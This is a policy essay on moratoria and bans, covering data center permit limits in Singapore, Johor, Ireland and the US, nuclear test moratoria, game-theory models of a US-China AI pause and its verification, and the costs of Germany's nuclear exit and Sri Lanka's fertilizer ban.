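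Scarcity made the permits even more valuable. w.media's *Hyperscale, AI drive APAC'S DC growth amid power, regulatory constraints* puts the average monthly rent at $403 per kilowatt in Singapore, compared with $295 in Hong Kong. At that rate, a full 50-megawatt data center in Singapore would collect about $240 million a year. Building it would cost roughly $730 million at the 2025 price of $14.53 per watt given in JD Supra's *Singapore Announces Data Center Capacity Allocation Call*. The rent also has to cover land, staff and other costs, and large customers usually negotiate discounts, but it still leaves considerable money for green energy.

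Singapore had partly created that scarcity. Its restrictions kept rents high, and applicants gave up some of the extra profit in return for permission to build. Their customers, many of them businesses in Singapore, were paying for part of the concession. All four winners in 2026 already had data centers there, so they had also benefited from the shortage as landlords.

The two competitions produced real concessions even though a substantial amount of activity moved elsewhere. But the country had more than 20 applicants bidding against each other, which put it in a much stronger position than negotiating with one company would have. It might have obtained similar terms without a pause by rationing permits from the start. The terms covered only 280 megawatts and concerned energy, connections and investment, and none required anyone to test an AI model.

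Johor has since become more demanding too. It tightened its vetting in 2024, and in late 2025 it banned two types of data center that use extremely large amounts of water. Developers have to show where the electricity for new projects will come from. Residents near one complex held the country's first protests against data centers. According to a forecast in Hsiao (2026), *Johor's power grid faces mounting strain as data centre pipeline expands*, data centers will use about 40 percent of the state's electricity by 2035. An analyst at the property firm Savills told AsiaOne that interest in Thailand was already increasing, so some projects may move again. But each move takes time, and Johor still has better infrastructure than most alternatives.

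### Ireland as a comparison

Ireland also restricted data centers because its electricity grid was strained, but it had no equivalent of Johor just across the border. In November 2021 its energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, told grid operators to judge applications partly by whether the location was already short of power and whether the data center could supply its own. EirGrid, which runs the national transmission system, then indicated that new data centers around Dublin were unlikely to get connections until about 2028.

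Data centers' share of Irish electricity use nevertheless rose from 14 percent in 2021 to 22 percent in 2024, according to the Central Statistics Office. Developers with existing connection agreements could keep expanding. Some others tried to connect to the gas network and generate their own electricity, which would have let them avoid the restriction without leaving the country. It is hard to tell how much of the growth in data centers across Europe in those years was due to the restriction in Dublin, because the AI boom would explain much of it.

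The regulator eased the restrictions in December 2025 but attached costly conditions. New data centers must provide generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match the power they request, and that equipment must take part in the electricity market. After a transition period of several years, they must also meet at least 80 percent of their annual demand with additional renewable electricity generated in Ireland.

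Ireland's approach resembles Singapore's, and Dublin has some of the same attractions. Large cloud companies already operate groups of data centers there, and a new one is most useful to them near the others. Ireland is therefore some evidence that an established hub can demand a lot from developers. But data centers take years to build, so it's too early to know how many developers will accept the new terms. Also, when the grid is full, a developer who brings a power plant is partly supplying what the project needs to operate at all, and might have done so without a restriction.

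### Relocation within the United States

American data center developers can move to another county or state and keep the same customers and national legal system, so a county seems much more exposed to leakage than Singapore was. The evidence for this is mostly predictions. Purser expects moratoria in Democratic states and towns to shift construction to more conservative places with looser rules, and treats this as a reason to avoid moratoria. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Statewide or Regional Moratorium on Data Center Development* similarly warns that city and county moratoria may push projects into the next district, but treats this as a reason for moratoria to cover larger areas.

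The AI Now Institute describes one data center project that did move. After meeting opposition in Memphis, Tennessee, it went across the state line to Mississippi, where Elon Musk's company xAI announced a $20 billion facility in January 2026. The institute points out that the same people still breathe the same air. But it attributes the move to local opposition, not to a moratorium, so even this example isn't direct evidence of what a ban does.

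A developer's withdrawal from Oldham County, Kentucky, is a clearer response to a ban, but nobody has shown that the project moved elsewhere. Troutman's *Policymakers Consider Temporary Pause on AI Data Center Construction* (2026), by a law firm that advises developers, describes how the county removed its moratorium's exemption for pending applications. A developer who had already applied to build a 100-megawatt data center then gave up on the site. Leakage was 100 percent if the developer later built the same data center in another county, and zero if it dropped the project. The same information is missing for the 48 blocked or delayed projects that Taylor and Levin cite, and researchers could learn a lot by tracing where each developer went next.

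Even a complete list of moves would not by itself show which ones bans caused, because developers also move for other reasons. Zander reports in *Core data center markets across the globe race to increase supply* that large cloud companies were turning to places such as Richmond, Virginia, because of high demand and limited space in the main markets. Gordon Dolven of the property firm CBRE told World Property Journal that power shortages were driving companies to regions that could connect them sooner. A developer that leaves a county with both a moratorium and a five-year wait for electricity might have left without the moratorium.

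### What can reduce leakage

A ban over a larger area removes the nearest alternatives. Developers can avoid a county moratorium by building in the next county, but to avoid a statewide one they have to cross a state line, where they may need a different utility and new customers for the site. A utility can have a similar effect without legislation. AEP Ohio refused new data center connections to its grid until July 2025, so developers couldn't get around the refusal by choosing another town that the utility served.

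Likely destinations are also becoming less attractive to developers. Troutman reports that 28 of the 38 states with tax incentives for data centers were considering bills to end or reduce them. Each such change makes moving less profitable, which strengthens a town's negotiating position even if the developer could still move.

A national ban would apply across the whole country but not abroad. Purser notes that data center capacity in the Middle East is expected to grow from 1 gigawatt to 3.3 within five years, and that Saudi Arabia has set aside $40 billion for AI. She contrasts data centers with nuclear weapons programs, which need rare materials that governments can control. Data centers need land, cooling and fiber-optic cable, which are available in many countries. Advanced chips are the main exception, which is why the export limits in the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill matter. Purser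 accepts that the United States has real power over the chip supply but thinks this power is weakening, because export controls encourage countries such as China to develop their own chips. Whether a pause would give China the lead in frontier AI also depends on how China would respond.

Supporters of local bans can reply that developers have fewer places to go than critics suppose, because electricity is scarce almost everywhere. The strength of this reply depends on what limits construction. If the limit is grid connections, and every region already has more applicants than it can connect, a developer who leaves a county with a ban can build elsewhere only by taking a connection that someone else would have used. Total construction then falls by nearly as much as the ban blocks, and leakage is close to zero.

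If chip supply is the limit, a local ban accomplishes much less. A company that can't install its chips in one county will put them in another building elsewhere, so total computing hardly changes. This matters most to people worried about frontier AI, because companies can train models far from their users. Residents who care about noise or their water supply may be satisfied with a ban that moves the data center 50 miles away, but the same ban does nothing for someone who fears what the model could do.

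## Whether one country's pause can move a rival

A government that halts frontier AI development at home has no power over laboratories abroad, so China could legally carry on if the United States stopped. Some people still hope that an American pause would persuade China to stop too.

A ban puts pressure on a company by leaving it worse off if there is no deal, but a country that pauses its own work usually leaves its rival better off without a deal, because the rival can continue with less competition. The rival therefore needs some other reason to give anything in return. It might fear that the first country will start again, or it might have already wanted to stop but not trusted the first country to do the same.

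### Osgood's small steps

In his 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a strategy for dealing with this kind of mistrust. He thought that each superpower saw the other's weapons as a threat and responded with more of its own. To reverse the arms race, one side would announce a conciliatory step, take it, and invite the other to reciprocate. The first side would take a larger step if the other did so, and could resume what it had been doing if not.

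Each step has to meet two conflicting requirements. According to Matthew Bunn's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (Belfer Center), Osgood wanted steps small and reversible enough to leave the country safe, but large and indisputable enough to convince an adversary that something had changed. *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit* (1961), a report on his ideas for a student disarmament group, gives two examples: withdrawing from some foreign bases, and letting an early-warning system serve both sides, to show that the country didn't intend to strike first.

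The critical article *Unilateral Initiatives* points out that such steps fall well short of unilateral disarmament. Their supporters accept some risk but think that continuing the arms race is riskier. The strategy works only if mistrust is the main obstacle, because a rival that wants to win can take the advantage and offer nothing back.

### Nuclear test moratoria, 1958 to 1996

Governments have tried halting nuclear tests several times, sometimes together and sometimes alone.

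| Halt | Offer | Response | Could others detect a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | No tests during treaty talks | The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped; the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 | Yes in the air, often not for small tests underground |
| 1963 | No American tests in the atmosphere if others refrained | A treaty within two months | Yes, without inspectors |
| 1985 | No Soviet tests of any kind | The United States kept testing | Partly; Moscow offered to admit inspectors |
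| 1992 | No American tests for at least nine months | Russia and France had already stopped; China tested until 1996 | Yes, except for very small tests |
| 1996 | A treaty against all nuclear explosions | 187 signatures, but the treaty is not in force | Yes, except for very small tests |

In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests while the three nuclear powers negotiated a treaty, and the Soviet Union accepted within days. The American halt began on October 31. The Soviet Union tested twice more in the first days of November and then stopped.

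Nobody policed the halt, and a small underground explosion could pass for an earthquake, though a large one in the air was hard to hide. American negotiators therefore insisted on inspections. The Arms Control Association recounts that Moscow wanted to agree on a treaty first and discuss verification afterward. Soviet leaders had greatly exaggerated how many nuclear weapons they could deliver, and the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that they feared inspectors would find this out.

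In 1959 the United States extended its halt on nuclear tests to the end of the year. The Soviet Union then announced that it wouldn't test until another country did. Time observed that the United States now had to either take the blame for resuming tests or let the halt continue. France, which had never joined the halt, tested its first bomb in February 1960. That May the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane, and the test-ban talks collapsed for the rest of Eisenhower's term.

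By 1961 the American military wanted to resume nuclear testing. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the halt was delaying new weapons and endangering the country, while President Kennedy and his secretary of state had misgivings about ending it. The Soviet Union resumed first, on September 1, with a series of tests so extensive that it must have been preparing during the halt. The United States followed later that month. Burr and Montford (2003) attribute the end of the moratorium to pressure for testing on both sides.

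In June 1963 Kennedy tried something narrower, announcing that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't either. In August the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space. Bunn sees this as a success for Osgood's strategy, and notes that the superpowers also made matching cuts in military budgets, production of nuclear material for weapons, and troops in Central Europe.

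The announcement was probably only partly responsible. Kennedy and the British prime minister had proposed an atmospheric ban in September 1961, and the Soviet Union had turned it down. Since then, the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments. When Kennedy announced the halt, he also announced that Moscow had already agreed to host new talks.

It helped that Kennedy was giving up little, since the United States had finished a large series of atmospheric tests in 1962 and could continue testing underground. Limiting the halt to the atmosphere also avoided the dispute over inspections, because fallout would reveal a violation. But detection didn't guarantee a public response. Underground tests by both countries sometimes leaked radioactive material across borders after 1963, and documents published by the National Security Archive (2013) show that the two governments tacitly agreed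 to keep their complaints secret.

The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev made a larger offer in 1985. He stopped all Soviet nuclear tests on August 6, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to join. The Reagan administration dismissed this as propaganda. In December, Time reported, Gorbachev offered to let American inspectors into the country if Reagan agreed to a joint halt. The Soviets had refused inspections for 25 years, and the offer weakened the argument that nobody could verify a ban.

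Reagan still refused. His spokesman told reporters that nuclear weapons would remain an important part of American deterrence for the foreseeable future, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Won't Test A-Arms if U.S. Doesn't*. So the administration had its own reasons for wanting to test, which reassurance about Soviet behavior didn't remove.

Gorbachev kept extending the halt anyway. In March 1986 he promised to continue it until the next American test. The Christian Science Monitor's *Ins and outs of Gorbachev's nuclear test ban* reports that this test took place on April 10 and the Soviet news agency announced the end of the halt the next day. After the Chernobyl accident later that month, Gorbachev extended the halt to August, and then to January 1987. American government analysts who monitored foreign broadcasts thought the last extension was aimed mainly at Reagan's critics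 in Western Europe and the United States (FBIS, 1986).

By December 1986 the Soviet government had counted 24 American tests during its halt. It complained that it "cannot show unilateral restraint indefinitely", as the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported, and it resumed testing in February 1987. The halt may have helped bring about the new negotiations on testing that the two countries began later that year, but there is no known American test that it stopped.

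The next round of test moratoria was more successful. Herzog and Parson describe how protests over radiation leaks helped bring about a new Soviet halt in 1991. France followed in 1992, partly because of its own antinuclear movement. The French decision influenced the U.S. Congress, which that autumn suspended American tests until at least July 1993 and set conditions for resuming them. President Clinton extended the suspension while negotiators worked on a treaty.

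Not every country responded in kind. China continued testing until July 1996, and France resumed in 1995 until international protests led it to stop again. Both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, so each had finished the tests it wanted most before accepting a permanent ban.

Herzog and Parson conclude that unilateral halts to nuclear testing made the 1963 and 1996 treaties easier to negotiate by signaling cooperation and showing that stopping was practical. They also credit the halts with creating an international norm that discouraged testing even without a treaty in force. But they acknowledge that countries may have been losing interest in testing anyway, because the Cold War was over and new methods let governments check their weapons without exploding them. Gorbachev's halt also signaled cooperation and showed that stopping was practical, but it failed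 because the United States still wanted to test.

### The test moratorium in 2026

The 1996 treaty cannot take effect until all 44 countries that had nuclear technology when it was written ratify it. Nine have not, including the United States, China and Russia. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted the same status as the United States and would not test first, according to AFSA, the American diplomats' association. The Arms Control Association's *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don't Make a Right* says the treaty and the informal moratorium face "unprecedented new challenges."

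In October 2025, President Trump ordered nuclear testing to resume "on an equal basis" with other countries. In February 2026, American officials accused China of secretly carrying out a nuclear test on June 22, 2020. According to Liang, Kimball and Flatoff in *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*, the officials claimed that China hid the test by decoupling, which means setting off the explosion inside a large cavity to muffle the shock. Russia and China both deny testing (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

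The alleged tests are the kind that are hardest for monitoring stations to identify. Schneider (2026), in *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing*, defends the order and quotes an official as saying that China had prepared for tests equivalent to hundreds of tons of conventional explosive. The Hiroshima bomb was equivalent to about 15,000 tons. If the accusation is true, the moratorium restrained the United States more than China. An ambiguous signal may be enough to end the moratorium even if the accusation is false.

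A senior official announced in February that the United States was ready for low-yield nuclear tests (AFP, *US ready to carry out low-yield nuclear tests*, 2026). At the end of August the United Nations was still warning against a resumption of testing. On September 30 the NNSA, the American nuclear weapons agency, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its detection of small tests (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment to the accusations against China. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that the administration was also seeking reciprocal visits to American and Chinese nuclear sites.

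*Experts* (Losey, 2025) reports that some experts think a full return to nuclear testing would help America's rivals most, because other countries would test too and could catch up on nuclear knowledge. The United States has more data from past tests than any other country, so a joint halt preserves its advantage. A country that leads in AI might value a joint halt for the same reason, and a country that is behind might distrust it.

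### When pausing is each state's best choice

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to show when the usual argument against pausing AI is wrong. That argument is that each country does better by racing, whatever the other does.

In their model, two states are trying to build superintelligence, and each decides once whether to race or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of the superintelligence, a figure based on expert surveys. A state that pauses takes full precautions and avoids that risk, but is more likely to lose to a racing rival. Even if both states pause, one of them eventually builds superintelligence safely, so "pause" here does not mean halting development for good.

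A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage: at W = 1 the winner takes everything, and at W = 0 losing is as good as winning. If either state loses control, both pay a cost C. A state's expected payoff is

p[s − (1 − s)C] + (1 − p)[r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C]

where p is its chance of winning, s is its chance of keeping control if it wins, and r is the rival's. Both s and r are 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

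Suppose the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything, and losing control is four times as bad as a safe win is good. In one of the paper's settings, racing against a state that has paused raises the racer's chance of winning from 50 percent to 82 percent. The first state's payoffs are then:

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| First state pauses | 0.50 | −0.31 |
| First state races | 0.20 | −0.18 |

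The first state should race if its rival races but pause if its rival pauses, because the extra chance of winning by racing alone isn't worth the extra chance of disaster. Mutual racing and a mutual pause are therefore both stable, and both states prefer the pause. They need only enough trust to reach it, which is the situation Osgood had in mind.

This holds when C is between about 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6, each state races whatever the other does, so a unilateral pause helps the rival. Above 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the lower threshold drops to about 0.8, so a credible promise to share the benefits of AI could make a joint pause easier to reach.

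A large lead changes the result. Suppose the leader would win nine times out of ten if both states made the same choice, and C is 2. The leader is then better off pausing whatever the follower does, because its risk of losing control matters more than the small chance that the follower will overtake it. The follower is better off racing because this gives it a much better chance of winning. The leader's pause doesn't change the follower's choice, and the leader can't credibly threaten to resume, because it would rather stay paused.

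Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly, which would move the world toward a joint pause. They cite expert statements, opinion polls, new government safety institutes and a 2023 declaration on AI risk by 28 countries. This is fairly weak evidence about C, because setting up an institute is a much smaller sacrifice for a government than giving up a technological lead. The model also assumes that both states face the same C and that each chooses only once, so it can't show whether a small first step would build trust, as Osgood hoped.

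### How growing computing power shortens the time to catch a cheat

If two states agree to pause, each still has to find out in time if the other secretly resumes. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how much time they have and explains why it shrinks.

In Gan's example, a leader is six months ahead of a follower. The follower gets 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader's ideas as they spread, and the rest from its own research. If the leader stops, the follower has fewer new ideas to copy, so it slows as it gets closer and takes 12 months to catch up instead of six.

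During a joint pause, neither side's models improve, but both keep acquiring chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a follower that starts cheating later has more computing power and catches up faster. After 12 months of compliance, it needs 8.6 months to reach the leader's level, and after 24 months it needs 5.7.

Suppose inspectors take ten months to discover a secret program. If the follower starts cheating on the first day of the pause, they discover it in time, but if it starts a year later, it overtakes the leader before they find anything. The same inspections would then be inadequate even though both countries had kept the agreement for a year and the visible gap between their models had not changed.

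More intensive monitoring could make up for the lost time, but it costs money. In Gan's example, each country values cooperation at 2.5 and an open race at 1, so neither will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. Enough monitoring to deter cheating costs each country about 0.9 at the start of the pause. The cost reaches 1.5 after 18.9 months, and beyond that point both countries would rather race. After 24 months it is 1.8.

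Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it would prevent an agreement from the start. If both countries also had to do the same amount of safety research, the agreement could last 25.5 months, because cooperation would be safer and so worth more. But if the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement would work at the original monitoring cost.

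Gan chose these values for illustration, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. The figure also depends on what counts as successful cheating. In the example, the least monitoring that deters a follower from cheating would catch it in time in only about 32 percent of cases, which might not satisfy people who think one secret project could kill everyone. Gan also calculates that a follower that cheats from the start and overtakes the leader during a 36-month pause still finishes second, because the leader moves faster once it restarts. The 18.9-month figure therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

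The threat to restart can also fail because the leader would not want to carry it out, as in the lopsided version of Roussel's game. In the scenario behind Gan's example, an immediate race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. A leader that believed this would rather stay paused than restart, even after catching the follower cheating. Its threat would become credible only after about six months, once safety research had made a race less dangerous. The people who fear AI most may therefore find it hardest to make a credible threat to resume development.

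### A unilateral pause, a conditional offer and a treaty

A unilateral American pause would gain limited time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Gan's figure of 12 months is longer because Gan assumes that Chinese progress depends heavily on American ideas. In that scenario, a 12-month pause by the leader alone reduces the chance of catastrophe from 80 percent to 29 percent, and a joint pause of the same length reduces it to 27 percent. But a joint pause can last longer, and two years would reduce the chance to 7 percent.

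Those figures assume that the first country to finish the transition to very capable AI somehow also ends the danger from the other country's program. If the second country continues its program, the chance of catastrophe after a two-year joint pause is 79 percent. The value of gaining time therefore depends heavily on what the leading country could do with that time.

The United States could make a conditional offer, closer to Kennedy's, and promise not to train models above a certain size as long as China did the same. Such an offer might be enough in the middle range of Roussel's game, where each state wants to pause if the other does. If China refused or cheated, the United States could resume, and would have lost less than under an unconditional pause.

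But Kennedy's offer worked partly because nobody could hide an atmospheric test. A training run produces no fallout and may look from outside like any other use of a data center. An offer modeled on his might have to begin with something easier to check, such as declaring the locations of large data centers or admitting a few inspectors. A fixed waiting period between models, which Dario Amodei of Anthropic has proposed for American companies, would be small and reversible in Osgood's sense, though outsiders would still need a way to confirm it.

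The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, deals with detection directly. The institute thinks that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would probably cause human extinction. The treaty would work as follows:

- The United States and China would lead a council that governs the agreement, and would press other countries to join.
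- Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring.
- Governments would track down existing AI chips and put any group more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in monitored facilities.
- Members would prohibit research that could lead to superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify.
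- They could respond to violations with sanctions at first, and later by disrupting the project.

Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the treaty's strict limits would allow. The treaty would also ban research because better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by about two-thirds each year. Without that ban, the limits would have to keep falling until they covered ordinary computers.

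Restrictions would end when, for example, researchers had successfully solved alignment problems (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend) for several years and broadly agreed on methods for superintelligence. Scher and colleagues accept that this could take decades. Gan's results suggest that the treaty could last that long only if it also controlled the growth of computing power available for a secret project, which chip inspections would help to do. Scher and colleagues considered destroying existing chips and dismantling chip factories, which could force a cheating country to spend a decade or more rebuilding. They decided against it so that people could keep using current AI.

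They also concede that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign. Their plan therefore starts with smaller measures to build confidence and transparency, much as Osgood's did. A complete treaty would protect each country far more than a conditional offer, but it would require inspectors inside both countries' most valuable computing facilities. Soviet leaders refused a few visits to investigate possible tests because they feared spying, and AI companies also have secrets to protect.

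### Whether China has its own reasons to stop

After thousands of people signed a statement against superintelligence in October 2025, James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that a ban would "hand an enormous advantage to China." Roussel and colleagues report that the institute cited the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive had just announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion.

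Supporters of a pause reply that an uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger everyone, including China, whichever country lost control of it, and would threaten the Chinese Communist Party's hold on power. China signed the 2023 declaration on AI risk, and that year its regulators began requiring security assessments before companies offer many chatbots to the public. Scher and colleagues expect leaders in both countries to accept a halt once they understand the danger.

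The reply is strongest against the idea that China would race under any circumstances, but it gives less reason to expect China to follow an American pause. The chatbot rules show that the party will accept some commercial cost for political control, but they mainly concern the content AI produces for the public, and Chinese companies have built competitive models under them. A government that fears superintelligence could still prefer to catch up before negotiating, much as China finished its nuclear tests before signing the 1996 test ban treaty.

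Official policy in 2025 gave little sign that either government was about to stop AI development. The Trump administration called its AI plan *Winning the Race*. Days later China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world organization for AI cooperation, but not a halt. The American request for visits to nuclear sites in October 2026 concerned a different technology, but Beijing's response would be some evidence of whether it will accept American inspectors at all.

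An American offer would also have to look fair. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under international control. One study reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The same study argues that the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only when each superpower could badly hurt the other.

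A joint halt on frontier AI would similarly freeze the American lead while the halt lasted. China might want something in exchange, such as access to advanced chips or a guaranteed share of the benefits when development resumed. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would lose its lead under their treaty. That might make the treaty more attractive to Beijing, but it would also make Washington harder to persuade.

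## Technology bans that left things worse

A ban also harms the people who impose it, and a government's threat to halt a technology is weak if it expects the halt to seriously harm its own voters. Several governments have banned technologies and done considerable harm at home, and economists have measured part of it fairly well.

### How to judge a backfire

A ban backfires if the result is worse, judged by the ban's own aims, than what would probably have happened without it. To show this, a critic has to state those aims, estimate what would have happened otherwise, and separate the harm the ban caused from harm that merely followed it.

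People often disagree about what a ban was meant to achieve. Germany closed nuclear plants to remove the risk of an accident, and a closed reactor is less likely to melt down. But if the aim was to protect people's health more generally, deaths from coal smoke count against the policy. Critics can make almost any ban look like a failure by judging it against an aim its supporters never had, and supporters can define the aim too narrowly, so that merely stopping the activity counts as success.

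Whether things get better or worse after a ban is weak evidence of what the ban caused. Germany shut its last three reactors in April 2023, and its coal plants produced much less electricity that year than the year before. But demand was weak and Germany was importing more power, so the drop doesn't show that closing reactors reduces coal burning.

### Germany's nuclear exit

After the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan in March 2011, Angela Merkel's government took eight of Germany's seventeen reactors offline within days, calling this a moratorium. By the end of May it had decided to keep the eight closed and shut the other nine by 2022. Two of the nine had closed by 2017.

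Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated what would have happened if the ten reactors had kept running. They couldn't simply compare the years before and after 2011, because coal became cheaper, companies opened and closed other plants, and wind and solar power grew quickly.

Instead they trained a machine learning model to predict how much electricity each power plant would produce in a given hour. The model used demand, weather, fuel costs and the features of each plant, and treated each border connection as another plant that could supply or absorb power. Hourly records for individual plants existed only from 2015, so they also used it to estimate output in earlier years. On data held back from its training, the model explained 61 percent of the variation in plants' hourly output and 93 percent of the variation in their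 annual output.

The economists then ran the model twice for the whole period. One run followed what Germany did. In the other, the closed reactors operated at an average of 80 percent of capacity, so other plants had less demand to meet. Fuel prices, weather and renewable output were the same in both runs, so cheap coal can't explain the difference between them. Winters sets out the results in *The Unintended Consequences*.

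| Average terawatt-hours a year | With the exit | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 86.2 | 139.4 | −53.2 |
| Hard coal | 118.3 | 89.8 | +28.5 |
| Lignite (brown coal) | 160.4 | 154.3 | +6.1 |
| Gas | 39.8 | 31.6 | +8.2 |
| Oil | 11.1 | 10.7 | +0.4 |
| Net imports | −17.2 | −27.4 | +10.2 |
| Renewables and others | 175.8 | 175.8 | 0 |

Fossil fuels replaced about four fifths of Germany's lost nuclear power. Germany covered the rest mostly by exporting less electricity, though it remained a net exporter. Renewable power grew by more than the amount of nuclear power lost, but in the comparison scenario without the closures, it would have grown anyway and displaced coal.

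Jarvis and colleagues estimated deaths by combining each plant's extra pollution with published estimates of the health damage from pollution at that location. They found about 1,100 additional deaths a year, roughly four fifths of them from hard coal. They valued each death at $7.9 million, a standard kind of figure based on what people will pay to reduce small risks to their lives, for a total of $8.7 billion a year. Carbon emissions added $1.8 billion, higher operating costs $1.6 billion and illness $0.2 billion. They then subtracted a benefit of $0.2 billion from lower accident risk and less nuclear waste, which left a net cost of about $12.2 billion a year.

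The total depends heavily on these choices. With a value of $3 million per death, the lowest figure Jarvis and colleagues had seen for Germany, the annual cost is $6.4 billion. They also estimated deaths using air quality monitors near the plants, and got damages of $4.3 billion instead of $8.7 billion. They thought the two results agreed well, although one is half the other. The second method counted only the deaths of people living within 20 kilometers of a plant, so the lower figure is probably incomplete. The version published in 2022 gave a lower range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year.

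Even the low end is hard to justify by accident risk alone. In the 2020 version, Jarvis and colleagues supposed that the exit would cost $250 billion over 21 years and another Fukushima $750 billion. The exit would break even only if it removed a one-in-three chance of such an accident in Germany. They cite an estimate that the world has a 50 percent chance of an accident that bad every 60 to 150 years, and Germany had less than 4 percent of the world's reactors. If German reactors were as safe as the average, the chance over 21 years would be about 1 percent or less.

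The comparison is most open to criticism for assuming that Germany would have built as much wind and solar power without the exit. Many of the people who campaigned against nuclear power also campaigned for renewables, and after deciding on the exit the government raised its 2020 target for renewables' share of electricity from 30 percent to 35 percent. Claudia Kemfert, an energy economist quoted by Clean Energy Wire, argued that the shutdown "paves the way for the overdue expansion of renewable energies" and that any rise in fossil fuel use would be temporary.

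Jarvis and colleagues tested this by assuming that Germany would have produced 30 terawatt-hours less renewable power by 2017 if it had kept the reactors. Their estimate of the annual cost fell only to $10.4 billion. Deschenes (2022) adds in *Out of phase* that the reliance on coal and imports persisted through 2019, even after allowing for faster investment in renewables, so the effect may not have been temporary. Still, no model of power plants can show how much political support wind farms would have had if Germany had kept the reactors.

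Mark Delucchi, a research scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had a different complaint. He told Grist that everyone already knew coal probably cost society more than nuclear power, and that the more important question was how much nuclear energy the world should have in the long run. That is a fair point about energy policy, but estimating the harm from a ban still requires comparing coal with nuclear power, because people who lose one technology switch to another. Germany could also have limited coal when it closed the reactors, so some of the harm came from its failure to do so.

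The harm to the climate is less certain than the deaths. The European Union caps total emissions from power plants and heavy industry and lets companies trade permits. CLICCS (2025), a climate research group in Hamburg, describes a "waterbed effect": when Germany closes coal plants, permits get cheaper and companies elsewhere may emit more. Conversely, extra German coal burning uses up permits, so other companies may have to emit less, then or later. This doesn't help people near German coal plants, though it may have given people near other plants cleaner air.

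Other estimates of the harm vary widely. *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg* puts it at 5,800 deaths and 230 million tons of carbon dioxide equivalent. *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026), by the campaign group WePlanet, puts it at 24,000 deaths and 950 million tonnes by March 2026. Such totals depend on which years they cover and on what each author thinks Germany would have done with its reactors, coal plants and wind farms without the phase-out.

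Germany's nuclear exit was nevertheless politically sustainable. In a 2015 survey, 81 percent of residents supported it, and nobody could trace a particular death to a particular reactor closure. The companies that lost nuclear profits also owned coal and gas plants, which earned more. This probably softened their opposition, though they still sued. The Swedish company Vattenfall sought €4.7 billion (Harrison, 2023, *Efficacy of AI Activism*). In 2021 the government agreed to pay four companies a total of about €2.4 billion.

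### Sri Lanka's ban on chemical fertilizer

Sri Lankans felt the harm from their government's fertilizer ban within a year. Gotabaya Rajapaksa had promised during his 2019 presidential campaign to move the country to organic farming over ten years. In late April 2021 his cabinet approved a ban on importing chemical fertilizers and pesticides, which took effect in early May. Rajapaksa said farm chemicals were making people ill. The country was also short of foreign currency, and fertilizer imports cost it hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

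Most of Sri Lanka's farmers used chemical fertilizer. Compost contains far less nitrogen by weight, so replacing the fertilizer would have taken enormous amounts of compost, more than anyone was producing. The government ordered organic fertilizer from China, but Sri Lankan inspectors found harmful bacteria in samples and turned the first shipload away. In a survey that summer by Verité Research, a think tank in Colombo, about two thirds of farmers supported the change to organic farming, but most of them said they would need more than a year to make it.

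The government allowed some imports for tea growers in October and lifted the ban in late November, after nearly seven months. By then farmers had sown much of the main rice crop. According to the Department of Census and Statistics, that crop came to about 1.9 million tonnes, down from 3.1 million the year before. The country had grown nearly all its own rice, but now had to import hundreds of thousands of tonnes. The government promised rice farmers about $200 million in compensation. Tea, the largest agricultural export, fell from about 299 million kilograms in 2021 to 252 million in 2022, the smallest crop in 25 years.

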